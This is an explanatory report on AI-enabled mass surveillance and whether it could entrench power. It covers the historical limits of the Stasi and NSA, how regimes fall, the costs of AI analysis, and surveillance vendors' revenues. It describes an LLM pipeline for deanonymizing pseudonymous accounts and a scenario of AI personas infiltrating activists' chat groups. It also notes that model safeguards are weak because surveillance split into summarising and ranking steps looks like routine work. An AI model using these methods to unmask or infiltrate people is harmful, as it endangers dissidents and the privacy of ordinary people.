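# AI-enabled mass surveillance and the durable concentration of power

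## What is AI-enabled mass surveillance, and when does power count as durable?

Mass surveillance is the collection or analysis of data on a whole population, without prior suspicion of each person in it. In targeted surveillance, the police or an intelligence service first pick a person or group and then watch them, for example by hacking a phone. Mass surveillance becomes AI-enabled when machine-learning software, which learns patterns from examples, does work that human watchers used to do. It can match a face on a street camera to a name, transcribe and translate phone calls, sort messages by subject, and join tax, travel and phone records into one profile per person (data fusion).

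*Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) identifies four properties of these systems that matter for politics. They process very large volumes of data in real time, they can trigger decisions without a human intervening, they predict what people will do, and outsiders cannot easily see how they reach a result.

The political worry is that a government or company could use AI-enabled mass surveillance to hold power for much longer than before. Many past regimes fell even though they relied on secret police. To judge whether AI could change that, it helps to know what used to limit surveillance and how rulers lose power.

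### The four steps of surveillance

Collecting means obtaining the raw record, such as a letter, a phone call, an informer's report or a camera image. Storing means keeping the record so that somebody can find it again. Analysing means working out who is in it, what it means and whether it matters, often by comparing it with other records. Acting means using the result, for example to arrest someone, refuse a passport, delete a post or raise a wage.

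*How Authoritarianism Transforms* (Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues, 2023) describes the work of dictators in nearly the same order. They gather information, analyse it, and then try to influence what people do and believe. Influencing belief counts as acting here, because a ruler who knows which grievance is spreading can respond with propaganda as well as police.

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, needed people at every step. In 1988 it had 91,015 full-time staff and 189,000 unofficial collaborators (informers), according to BStU, the agency that looked after its records. The best-known ratio comes from John Koehler's 1999 history of the ministry. According to Kirkus Reviews' *Stasi*, a review of that book, there was one full-time officer for every 166 citizens, or one spy for every 66 counting regular informers. The Gestapo had one officer for every 2,000 people and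 the Soviet KGB one for every 5,830. These ratios are estimates. BStU's numbers come to about one in 60 for a population of somewhat over 16 million, and a study reported in DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) raised the count of informers in 1989 from 174,000 to 189,000. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) point out in *Digital Repression in Autocracies* that most dictatorships could not have built anything on this scale, because it took thousands of loyal and trained staff.

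Even this workforce read only a fraction of what it could reach. Popplewell's *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989* (1992) reports that officers in the city of Erfurt opened 3,000 of the roughly 90,000 letters people posted each day. The ministry put much of what it learned on paper, and the Stasi Records Archive, in *Tasks and Structure*, counts more than 111 kilometres of files today. A former officer of the Stasi's central evaluation office, whom Popplewell cites, recalled that district offices compiled reports from the grassroots and provincial offices condensed them again, so headquarters no longer saw the original information.

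By the time of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, machines did most of the collecting and storing, but analysis had not kept up. In 2004 the agency held more than 85 billion records of phone and online calls and was adding 125 million a day, according to internal newsletters published in The Intercept's *Drowning in Information* (2016). Only half of its more than 2,300 "language missions" had qualified staff, and a division chief complained that there were too few analysts to monitor the networks the agency had already hacked.

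The newsletters came from the documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked in 2013. The Intercept's *NSA Officials Privately Criticize "Collect It All" Surveillance* (2015) drew on about a dozen more, in which the agency's own analysts worried about the same thing. One wrote in 2010: "We are drowning in information. And yet we know nothing. For sure." According to a training slideshow from GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, an analyst with three leads, one of them interesting, may have time to follow that one up. Three hundred leads with ten interesting ones are "probably not much use", because the analyst has no more time to go through them.

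Other NSA documents, however, describe the agency as adjusting well to the overload, and its 2013 budget request set aside $48.6 million for coping with it. In public, the agency presented the small share of traffic it read as a sign of restraint. NSA's *The National Security Agency* (2013), a statement from the weeks after the leak, estimated that the agency touched 1.6% of daily internet traffic and selected 0.025% of that for review, which is about 7 of the roughly 29,000 terabytes it touched each day. (The statement gives the product as 0.00004% of world traffic, but the figures multiply to 0.0004%.) A shortage of analysts could also explain the small share, and the figures alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, most people with records in the database had a practical protection, because no analyst would ever look at their records.

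The comparison between these two services has limits. *The Stasi and the HV A* (Spiekermann, 2014) cites the objection that the Stasi existed to secure the power of one party, whereas Western services are tasked with protecting citizens, or at least act as though they are. The Stasi also worked without oversight by courts or parliament. Both services, however, had too few people to make sense of what they collected. AI directly affects that shortage because it makes analysis cheaper.

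### How rulers stay in power, and who removes them

Authoritarian rulers rely on two main instruments, which they usually combine. Repression makes opposition harder or more dangerous through arrest, censorship, dismissal or violence. Co-optation buys support with benefits such as jobs, money or services. *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (Svolik, 2012) describes how the Syrian government used both in response to the Arab Spring in 2011. It froze electricity prices and raised the pay of public workers before protests reached the country, and by late April its forces were firing live rounds at demonstrators. Surveillance helps with both repression and co-optation because a ruler has to know whom to punish or reward.

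The public can bring a ruler down, and so can the elite of ministers, generals and party officials who share power with the ruler. Svolik's count of how leaders fall suggests that the elite do so more often. Between 1946 and 2008, 303 authoritarian leaders lost office by unconstitutional means that he could establish clearly. Insiders removed 205 of them. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed the remaining 16.

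The pattern is different for regimes than for leaders. When Leonid Brezhnev replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, the Communist Party went on ruling the Soviet Union. In the data that Frantz and colleagues use, coups ended about a third of the 198 authoritarian regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, and protests ended 16%. From 2001 to 2017, coups ended about 9% and protests ended 23%. Anyone who claims that surveillance makes power last therefore has to specify whose power, since a tool that protects a ruling party from protests may do nothing to protect its leader.

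Rulers also depend on the people who carry out their orders. The principal-agent problem is the risk that these people pursue their own interests by taking bribes, hiding bad news, refusing to shoot, or seizing power. Svolik stresses that the resources soldiers need to crush the opposition also let them turn on the ruler. In Romania in December 1989, the army stopped using force against protesters as demonstrations spread across the country. Within three days the dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, was under arrest, and after a summary military trial soldiers shot him and his wife. Tunisia's president Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who had himself come to power by removing his predecessor, kept his army small and poorly equipped to reduce the risk that it would turn on him. A secret police force poses the same problem, because its officers know a great deal and the ruler has to trust them. Software that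 needs fewer officers might reduce the problem, but the ruler would still depend on the people who run it.

The public's political views are hard to know. Preference falsification means hiding one's real political views because stating them is risky. The economist Timur Kuran used the idea to explain why revolutions come as a surprise. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he argued that people who dislike their government hide their dislike as long as the opposition looks weak, so a government that appears unshakeable can lose its support after a slight, almost accidental rise in the opposition's apparent size.

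For example, suppose ten colleagues all want the government gone. The first will say so whatever the others do, the second will speak up after hearing one other person, the third after hearing two, and so on to the tenth, who needs to hear nine. Once the first speaks, the other nine follow. If the second colleague is a little more cautious and also needs to hear two people, the first speaks alone and nobody follows, although opinion in the two groups is almost the same. An observer who hears only what people say aloud cannot tell the groups apart before anyone speaks. *Now out of Never*, Kuran's later paper on the East European revolutions of 1989, adds that people who hid their hostility misled themselves as well as their rulers about whether an uprising could succeed.

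The chilling effect is a related but broader idea, in which people hold back lawful speech or action because they think they may be watched. They may stay silent or stay at home without voicing a false opinion, and the effect does not require that anyone is actually watching. Popplewell spent part of the summer of 1989 at a Czechoslovak university where students generally believed that one in five of their fellow students worked for the secret police. He writes that the fear limited discussion as much as it would have if the figure had been right. This complicates the story of the unread files, because a service that analyses very little can still keep people quiet if they believe it analyses everything.

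### Three grades of durability

Discussions of surveillance and power often mix up three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that surveillance suppresses protest, preventing demonstrations or ending them early, though the government may be no safer a year later. A stronger claim is entrenchment, which means that power becomes harder to remove but can still be removed. The strongest is lock-in, which means that power lasts indefinitely because no ordinary event, such as an uprising, a coup, an economic crisis or the death of a leader, would remove it.

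The hazard rate can be used to tell the last two apart. It is the chance that a regime ends in a given year, if it has lasted until then. Frantz and colleagues put it at 3.7% a year for authoritarian regimes between 2001 and 2017. If that rate applied to every regime and never changed, half would be gone after a little over 18 years and about 15 in 100 would reach their fiftieth year. If surveillance halved the rate, half would survive for 37 years and 39 in 100 would reach fifty. This would be a large political change, but it would still be entrenchment, because fewer than one regime in 100 would last 250 years. As long as the hazard rate stays above some fixed level greater than zero, every regime eventually falls.

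Lock-in requires the yearly rate at which regimes fall to keep dropping quickly towards zero. If the rate started at 3.7% and halved every ten years without limit, about 57 regimes in 100 would never fall. This calculation is not a forecast, and real rates differ between countries and jump in a crisis. But it indicates how much more evidence a claim of permanence needs than a claim of longer rule. Evidence about protest alone doesn't support either claim very well, because many leaders are removed by their own colleagues.

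The same questions apply to elected governments and companies in a different form. A democracy expects its voters to replace the government from time to time, so entrenchment there would mean that officeholders used surveillance to make their defeat less likely or to weaken the courts, parties and newspapers that check them. Barez and colleagues argue that this kind of surveillance already operates in countries usually classed as liberal democracies. Their examples include a secret Dutch system for scoring the risk of welfare fraud and the London police's use of live facial recognition at protests, which they link to a chilling effect on assembly. Competitors, customers and regulators can end a company's dominance, so the question there is whether holding data on most of a population makes that less likely each year.

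Writers disagree mainly about how much a shortage of analysts limited surveillance in the past. *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) argues that the NSA collected more than it could analyse, that existing language models can now do the analysis, and that whether a country has all-pervasive surveillance is "a matter of policy and budget priorities alone". On this view the main obstacle has gone, and rulers may no longer need a vast secret police whose loyalty is uncertain. Some writers also argue that such a regime could become impossible to remove. Sceptics can point to East Germany, where, in Popplewell's account, the Stasi had enormous powers in 1989 but failed adequately to predict or suppress the revolution. Besides the letters it left unread, the Stasi had to contend with citizens who concealed what they thought and officers who shared the Party's ideology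 and gave it a distorted picture of the country. Faster analysis would not obviously solve either of these problems, and it does not prevent a war, a failing economy or a dispute among leaders. Those who expect such regimes to last reply that the same software can also watch officials and generals.

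## What does AI change about the cost and reach of watching people?

Whether AI ends the shortage of analysts depends on how accurately it does their work and at what cost. Software could match photographs and search text for keywords long before the current generation of AI, but a person still had to judge what most of the material meant. Large language models, which learn to process and write text by training on enormous amounts of it, now do much of this judging, and many also accept images and sound.

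### Faces, cars and voices

Face-matching software turns a photograph into a list of numbers, so that two pictures of the same face give similar lists. A live system compares every passer-by with a watchlist and raises an alert when the similarity passes a threshold set by the operator. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives, where the system misses someone on the watchlist, but increases false positives, where it flags someone who isn't on it.

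In 2023, Britain's National Physical Laboratory sent volunteers past police cameras to test the facial recognition software that London's police use. With 10,000 faces on the watchlist and a match threshold of 0.6, the system recognised 89% of the volunteers who were on the list. It wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000, or roughly 17 people in a crowd of 100,000. Software has probably improved since then, but recognising people on a street will always be harder than at a passport desk, because they look down, wear hats and walk past in poor light.

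Gait recognition identifies people by the way they walk. It can work from behind or at a distance, when no camera has a view of the face, but it is weaker evidence because a long coat, a heavy bag or a new camera angle changes the measurements.

Number-plate readers are simpler. They photograph each passing car, convert the plate to text and store it with the time and place. One company, Flock Safety, owns much of the American network. The newsletter The Big Picture (2026) reports that more than 5,000 US police agencies use Flock's technology and that more than 130,000 plate readers are on US streets. A plate identifies a car, not its driver, and a single misread character points to the wrong car. Over a few weeks, though, the sightings of one car usually show where its owner lives and works.

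Speech recognition converts a recorded call to text, which a language model can then translate and summarise. Mistakes carry over from one stage to the next. If the transcript of a noisy call drops the word "not", the summary will give the opposite of what the caller said, and an officer who reads only the summary has no way to notice the error.

### What messages and pictures mean

A keyword search for "protest" would return a student's history essay and miss messages from a group that calls its march a picnic. A language model can use the surrounding conversation to sort messages by what the writer seems to intend. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), a study of how OpenAI's chatbot responds to requests for surveillance help, cites an earlier warning that language models could cheaply classify political dissent, which could lead people to censor themselves.

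Existing measurements mostly concern facts about people rather than their loyalties. AutoProfiler, a system of four cooperating AI agents, works out sensitive personal details from pseudonymous posts with a reported accuracy of 85–92%. But it is easier to check someone's home town than whether their joke about the president was hostile, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a model would identify opponents.

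Searching video used to require a separate detector for each target, such as a red car or an abandoned bag. Now an operator can ask about the footage in ordinary language and get an answer. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, treats this as part of a larger change, in which AI enables mass spying as computers and networks enabled mass surveillance. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union expects the same ability to spread from a few AI developers to ordinary security companies, and then to shops, malls and police cameras.

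An operator can also ask such questions about a person once somebody has joined the records. Data fusion requires little information. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that a postal code, date of birth and gender were enough to single out 87% of the US population. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points in place and time were enough to single out 95% of the people in a set of mobile-phone records. A few plate readings or camera sightings can therefore link an unnamed trail to a named record.

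### Unmasking anonymous accounts

Anonymous accounts have let people who fear identification speak in public. A skilled investigator could often work out who was behind an account, so the protection came mostly from the hours this took. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this protection is left.

Researchers began with 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn pages under their own names. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and usernames. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It named 226 people (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest. Of the names it gave, 90% were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so a million accounts would cost $1 million to $4 million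 at the same rate.

The researchers then built a cheaper method for large numbers of accounts. A model extracts clues from a person's posts, such as occupation, city and interests. A search finds the most similar profiles in a database, a cheap model compares the best candidates and picks one or none, and a stronger model checks that pick. The system gives an answer only if the stronger model is confident enough. The researchers used it to match 987 LinkedIn profiles against about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Tuned so that 99% of its answers were right, it found 45.1% of the people. An older technique, adapted from a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%. The new method's search found 4.4% without language models judging the candidates, so most of the gain came from that judging step.

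The task gets harder only slowly as the database grows. At 90% precision, recall fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 55.2% with 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extrapolate to about 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million, though 100 million is more than a thousand times the largest number they tested.

The main difficulty is that researchers can check an answer only if they already know the person's identity. People who link their account to their LinkedIn page were not trying very hard to hide, so the recall figures are probably too high for dissidents. The researchers argue that the precision figures should carry over better, because a system that abstains when it is unsure should not guess wrongly more often about careful people. In another test, where only one account in 10,000 had a match in the database, the method still found about 9% of those matches at 90% precision.

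People are easier to identify the more they write. In another test, the researchers separated 9,781 Reddit users' posts in the site's main film forum from their posts in smaller film forums, then tried to match the two halves using only opinions about films. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. A cautious person who posts rarely is still hard to identify, but it is much easier to identify an organiser who has to write every day to keep a movement going.

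The AI company Anthropic released interviews with 125 scientists about their work, partly redacted to keep the scientists anonymous. In one test, Lermen and colleagues used their agent to try to identify the 33 who discussed past research. By the researchers' own manual check, it identified nine correctly and two wrongly. It refused or gave no name in the other 22 cases. The researchers stress that the models used the same clues a good investigator would, so AI has mainly changed the cost.

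### Joining private groups

Messages in a private group are out of reach until a member shares them, so police forces have long sent in informers. In Ball's imagined American crackdown, the FBI runs hundreds of AI personas based in different cities. The personas build a posting history over months, gain people's trust, enter the Signal and Telegram groups where residents organise, and pass on meeting places and usernames.

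This is a scenario, though Ball argues that existing models could already carry it out. The nearest measurement comes from fraud research by Fred Heiding and colleagues, summarised by Lermen and colleagues, in which AI agents collected public information about people and wrote each of them a deceptive email. The agents built comprehensive profiles of 88% of their targets, and people clicked on the links about as often as on those in emails written by human experts. Persuading someone to click once is much easier than keeping up a false identity in a group whose members may want to meet. But a human informer must be paid and can be in only a few groups, while a single program could try thousands and lose little when members expel it.

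### What the reading costs

Suppose a country's 50 million people each send 100 messages a day, and each message is 20 tokens long. (A token is a short piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word.) A model monitoring all of them would process 5 billion messages, or 100 billion tokens, every day. At $0.10 per million tokens, this would cost $10,000 a day, or about seven cents per person per year.

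That price is realistic for a small model. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a study of hidden bias in language models, lists what its experiments cost at January 2026 prices. Those costs come to about 13 cents per million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, including a discount for non-urgent work, and 6.5 cents for Google's Gemma 3 12B.

If a person takes five seconds to read and judge a message, the country would need 6.9 million hours of reading a day, or about 868,000 people working eight hours every day. That is one reader for every 58 inhabitants, close to the share of East Germans who worked or informed for the Stasi. At $20 an hour, the readers would cost about 14,000 times as much as the model.

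| Who processes the day's messages | Assumption | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, each message once | 100 billion tokens at $0.10 per million | $10,000 |
| Small model, each message with the nine before it | 1 trillion tokens at $0.10 per million | $100,000 |
| Stronger model, a second look at one message in 1,000 | 10,000 tokens of background each, at about $1.03 per million | $52,000 |
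| Human readers | 5 seconds a message, $20 an hour | $139 million |

The price of the stronger model is the one *Biases in the Blind Spot* paid for GPT-5.2, which was also discounted. None of the rows includes the cost of obtaining the messages, storing them or writing long reports about them. But even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of a hundred, the model would still be far cheaper than the human readers.

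AI's cost advantage shrinks when the work needs care. *Large language model-enabled automated data extraction for concrete materials informatics* (2026) compared people and a model at copying experimental data out of 278 scientific papers. A person needed 21.6 minutes per paper, or $7.20 at $20 an hour. OpenAI's GPT-4o cost $1.17 per paper. It cost that much because the pipeline used about 257,000 input tokens per paper, at 25 times the token price in the example above. A sixfold saving would let an intelligence service do more of what it already does, whereas the saving of several thousand times on a quick sort of short messages makes it possible to include everyone's messages.

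Video is more expensive. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (March 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated that analysing footage from 100 million cameras in the United States would cost about $30 billion a year, or $300 per camera. He assumed one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame and $0.10 per million tokens. Stanley's figure of roughly ten cents for an hour of streamed video gives about $876 per camera per year. Paying guards $20 an hour to watch a single screen around the clock would cost about $175,000 a year.

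*Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) estimates the cost of analysing a month of video from 100 cameras, about what a small town might have, and finds that running highly capable models at large scale is too expensive for most organisations. This is compatible with Patel's estimate, which assumes a national government using a cheap model. But $30 billion is a lot even for a government, and the same assumptions give about $180 billion a year for the more than 600 million cameras in China reported by Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026).

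Patel expects the price of a given level of AI ability to fall tenfold each year, which would bring the American bill to $300 million within two years. A government can also save money today by using a cheap program to discard every frame in which nobody appears and sending the rest to a better model. Lermen and colleagues saved money in the same way, using a cheap model to choose among 100 candidates and an expensive one only to check its choice.

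### What stays hard

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read it. The calculation above does not apply to such messages, because a model cannot sort text that the government cannot obtain. *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026) considers an adversary who stores encrypted traffic in the hope of decrypting it later. Even before then, the adversary can sort the traffic, because the size and pattern of the data can reveal which app or website someone used. To get the words themselves, a government has to hack a phone, compel a company that holds a copy to hand it over, or get somebody into the conversation.

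Conversations that leave no record are even harder to monitor. A camera may show that two people met in a park, but not what they said. People who know about the cameras may move their most sensitive conversations to such places, which would slow any opposition but also make it less visible to the government.

Poor records also make surveillance harder. Ministries spell names differently, hold old addresses and refuse to share files, and most private cameras send footage only to their owners. Language models can help match the spellings, but they can't supply missing information. Alex Nyffenegger and colleagues found that even the best models available to them, which could often identify people from Wikipedia articles, struggled to do so from anonymised court decisions. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six surveillance and policing systems in the United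 States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, and lists the centralisation of administrative data for law enforcement among the features that made authoritarian use possible. A government that wants the full benefit of AI therefore has to correct and combine its records first, and other officials may resist this.

Somebody usually has to act on an alert. If the model in the example flagged one message in 1,000, it would produce 5 million alerts a day. At one minute each, checking them would occupy more than 10,000 people, and because real opponents are rare, most of the flagged messages would be harmless. A second, stronger model could do much of the checking for the $52,000 in the table, but people would still have to visit homes and question neighbours.

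Governments can avoid some of this labour by automating the punishment. Schneier on Security describes systems that would work like speed cameras for any rule, identifying the offender and issuing the fine at once. Blocking a bank card or cancelling a train ticket needs no officer either, but arrests and interrogations still do, so the saving is greatest for small penalties that reach many people. Operators can also skip the human checks, which saves money but punishes more people by mistake. Sania and colleagues found that weak compliance by the people using such systems made human oversight ineffective, in democracies as well as autocracies.

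AI companies can refuse to take part. Anthropic would not let the US military use its AI for mass surveillance, which led to a public dispute with the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth (WBUR, 2026). Patel doubts that such refusals can hold for long, because a government can choose a more willing supplier, and models that anyone can download will soon match today's best. Safeguards inside the models are also a weak barrier. Lermen and colleagues point out that their method consists of summarising, searching and ranking, which look like ordinary office work when a model receives them one at a time.

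### What intelligence agencies do with it

Intelligence agencies would gain more than most from automated analysis, since they already hold more data than their staff can examine. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026 by the London campaign group Privacy International after a year's research, concludes that British agencies appear to use AI to make sense of vast amounts of public and private data. The software can probably judge the mood of messages, map relationships, follow and predict movements, and pick out targets. The group thinks the change may matter as much as the public's move onto an unencrypted internet in the 1990s, which gave agencies a great deal to intercept.

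The evidence that AI is changing surveillance is mostly indirect. Heads of the CIA and of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, have said publicly that their agencies use AI for tasks that include summarising and finding important information in large collections. The British government allocated another £330 million over four years to a fund that invests in national security technology, and it hired Amazon to host the agencies' data, according to a 2021 report in the *Financial Times*. In the United States, officials reportedly used AI in 2025 to review foreign students' social media accounts as part of an effort to revoke visas. This is the most concrete case, though it concerns immigration control and not an intelligence agency.

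Privacy International's *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?* could not establish what systems the British agencies run or how widely they use them, because the agencies are outside the UK's freedom-of-information law. It relies on speeches, spending and leaked documents, and infers the rest from British police forces and agencies abroad. The uses it lists are plausible, given what commercial models can do, but unconfirmed. It cannot settle whether the agencies' software works well or whether they have cleared their old backlog of unread material.

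Privacy International makes a stronger argument about incentives. When analysis was scarce, agencies gained little from collecting records that nobody would open. When analysis costs less, those records have some value, so agencies have a reason to collect more. Privacy International expects them to move from investigating known threats to searching everyone's data for signs of future ones, and compares this to a change from spearfishing to trawling. Some officials also expect surveillance to reach more people. In 2025, Computer Weekly reported on a discussion chaired by Brian Leveson, the commissioner who oversees the use of investigatory powers in Britain, about research into public attitudes to data processing for national security. The magazine wrote that AI could let investigations cover far more people than was previously possible, and that the research found the public knew little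 about the agencies' work.

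## Is surveillance a main reason that governments and companies invest in AI?

Cheaper analysis gives intelligence agencies a reason to collect more data. The wish to watch people could also be a large part of why governments and companies pay for AI, in which case surveillance and AI would drive each other's growth. This idea can include three separate claims: that surveillance pays for some AI, that it shaped early computer vision (software that interprets images), and that it drives the present boom in AI spending. A contract with a police force could be evidence for the first claim without being evidence for the third.

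### Police footage and China's face-recognition companies

Police and other public security agencies in China hire private companies to process video from their street cameras. Face-recognition software improves when it trains on many images of the same faces from different angles, and the police hold far more of these than any company does. In 2019, the founder of a leading Chinese AI company told a government forum, "Government data are the biggest source of data for AI firms like us."

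Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, asked whether companies that gained access to such footage went on to release more software for commercial customers. They might release more, because a company can reuse the footage, or an algorithm trained on it, in a product for shops. They might also release less, because a company has a limited number of engineers, and those building a police system can't work on products for shops at the same time.

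The three economists identified 7,837 Chinese face-recognition companies and searched nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for their names. They counted the new products and upgrades that each company had registered with the industry ministry, and used a neural network trained on 13,000 hand-labelled products to sort the software by intended customer. Nobody outside the companies knew how much footage each one had received, so the economists instead used the number of high-resolution cameras per resident that the local government had already bought. They called a police contract "data-rich" if it came from a prefecture (the level of government below a province) with more cameras per resident than the median, and "data-scarce" if the prefecture had fewer.

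They compared each company's output before and after its first police contract, then tested whether output rose more after data-rich contracts than after data-scarce ones. Police contracts also bring money, reputation and contacts, but most of those benefits should cancel out because every company in the comparison had won a contract.

Three years after the contract, companies with data-rich contracts had released about 1.9 more commercial products than companies with data-scarce ones, which is 20.2% of their output before the contract. They had also released 2.9 more products for government, a rise of 51.9%. The true commercial effect could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.8 and 2.9 products. Eighteen months after the contract, the gap was only half a product, too small to distinguish from chance. Companies with data-scarce contracts also increased their commercial output, by about 5.8 products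 over the three years, so the richer data added roughly a third to the growth that followed a police contract anyway.

Well-equipped police forces chose better companies, but this doesn't seem to explain the whole effect of data-rich contracts. Companies with those contracts had already released 27.4 products on average, against 21.2 for the others, but the two groups' output followed similar trends before the contracts. The estimate barely changed when the economists adjusted for each company's age, funding and earlier output. It also held when they left out Beijing and Shanghai, and when they left out contracts in a company's home province, where political connections might have helped. To test whether a contract mainly advertised a company's quality, they looked at subsidiaries whose parent company had already won government work through another subsidiary, and found that data-rich contracts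 still made a difference.

This is good evidence that surveillance contracts produced some commercial AI, but it does not measure how much of the industry they account for. Only 1,095 of the 7,837 companies won any government contract. The study counts products and does not measure their quality or profits, and the neural network agreed with human labels about the intended customer only 72% of the time. The companies also benefited from state subsidies. An earlier version, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman's *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (2021), included a model of the wider economy in which a surveillance state's demand for AI can raise growth by accident, while distorting innovation and drawing resources away from other uses. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), a later study of how local unrest affects police purchases of AI, Beraja, Kao and colleagues write that they do not regard China's AI innovation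 as "primarily rooted in political repression".

### Who used the research

Patents that build on academic research provide evidence from outside China. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues analysed more than 19,000 papers presented between 1990 and 2020 at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition, one of the field's main meetings, and more than 23,000 patents citing them. According to Nature Asia's press release on the study, *コンピュータービジョンの研究が監視技術にどのように活用されているか* (2025), the number of papers that contributed to surveillance-related patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. American and Chinese researchers wrote far more of these papers than researchers from any other country. In a random sample of 100, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents involved extracting data about humans. Many papers referred to people as "objects", which can make the research's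 possible uses harder to see.

The results are easy to overinterpret. Software that extracts data about humans may track shoppers, but it may also keep a car from hitting a pedestrian. The conference also grew several-fold in those decades, so the fivefold rise alone does not show that surveillance took a larger share of the field. A patent can show who later used a piece of research, but not why someone funded it.

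Some computer vision research had a surveillance purpose from the start. In the 1990s a counter-drug programme of the US Department of Defense paid for FERET, a large collection of face photographs that let researchers compare their systems on the same test. The department's research agency later funded work on recognising people at a distance, including by their gait. However, the result that turned most of the field towards neural networks came in 2012 from a contest to label ordinary photographs, many showing animals and household objects. Academics had built the contest's photo collection for general research. Surveillance shaped face and gait recognition a great deal, but it was one influence among several on computer vision as a whole.

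### What governments spend

Neither China nor the United States publishes how much it spends on AI for surveillance. China's public security budget was roughly RMB 1.4 trillion a year (about $200 billion) in the early 2020s, but it covers police, courts and prisons, so much of it pays salaries. The United States disclosed spending $106.3 billion on national and military intelligence in the 2024 fiscal year, but it keeps the breakdown secret.

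Some smaller items are public. The budget law that Congress passed in July 2025 gave the US border agency about $6.2 billion to spend by 2029 on technology that includes inspection machines, aircraft, AI and surveillance equipment. The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026) puts federal spending on data from private companies in the "billions", without a breakdown. The database of Chinese contracts that Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman used includes 28,023 that went to face-recognition companies. In one of these, from 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. Counts like these show that the buying was widespread, but not how much it cost in total.

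### What surveillance vendors earn

The financial accounts of companies that sell surveillance systems give a better idea of the scale, though most of these companies also sell other things.

Hikvision, based in Hangzhou, is one of the world's largest makers of security cameras. Its 2025 revenue was RMB 92.51 billion ($12.95 billion), almost unchanged from the year before, according to sen.news' *Hikvision Reports Flat Growth Improving Margins*. *海康威视前三季度净利同比大增近四成* (郑, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that revenue rose 12.6% to RMB 74.04 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

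Much of Hikvision's revenue does not come from the Chinese state. Overseas sales in its main business made up 29.42% of its revenue in 2025. Its "innovative businesses", such as robots, smart-home cameras and car electronics, supplied 32.4% of revenue in the first half of 2026. According to Hikvision's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), these two parts together brought in more revenue than its main business in China for the first time in 2024. The main business in China includes sales to large companies and small shops as well as to public bodies.

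The American company Palantir sells data-fusion software to customers that include the US military and the immigration agency ICE. Dina (2026), in *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time*, reports revenue of $2.31 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 96% more than a year earlier. American companies paid $984 million of this, up 148%, and the US government paid $953 million, up 96%. At the third-quarter level, the government would pay about $3.8 billion a year, which covers military logistics and planning as well as tracking people.

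Palantir also shows why a surveillance vendor's revenue is a poor measure of investment in AI. The company builds on other companies' large language models instead of developing its own, according to The Information's *Palantir’s Rocket Ship Growth*. It also builds very little AI infrastructure. In the first half of 2026, its operations generated $2.1 billion in cash, but it spent only $22 million on long-lived assets such as buildings and computers.

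Flock Safety, the plate-reader company, is much smaller. *From an $8.3 billion valuation to mass layoffs* (Overcash, 2026) reports that its annual recurring revenue passed $500 million in the first half of 2026. Its cameras work in more than 5,000 communities in 49 states, according to *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026), so its average revenue is around $100,000 per community. Flock says that its customers own the data and that it typically deletes them after 30 days. However, the inspector general who oversees the Los Angeles police found at least one contract that let Flock keep data for five years and use them for any purpose it chose. Terms like these can make the records valuable to a vendor, in addition to the subscription fee.

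Flock's growth has since slowed. Nearly 300 state and local governments cancelled or declined to renew agreements with the company between January and early December 2026, and on December 2 it announced it would cut 28% of its staff. Flock Safety's *An Important Update on Our Team* describes a new focus on drones, plate readers and community safety. Overcash notes that a city may drop the vendor and keep the technology. Denver's council rejected a $666,000 extension of its Flock contract in 2025, and less than a year later the city paid a competitor, Axon, $150,000 for plate readers.

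| Company | Revenue | What the figure includes besides state surveillance |
|---|---|---|
| Hikvision | $12.95 billion (2025) | Private customers, robots, home cameras, car electronics |
| Palantir | about $8.53 billion (company forecast for 2026) | Business software and military planning, about 43% of it from US companies in the third quarter |
| Flock | over $500 million (annual rate, first half of 2026) | Cameras for businesses and residents' associations |

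Together these come to about $22 billion a year. The list omits large vendors such as Dahua, Huawei and Motorola, so the whole industry earns more. But a good part of the $22 billion is unrelated to watching a population.

### How advertising turns behaviour into revenue

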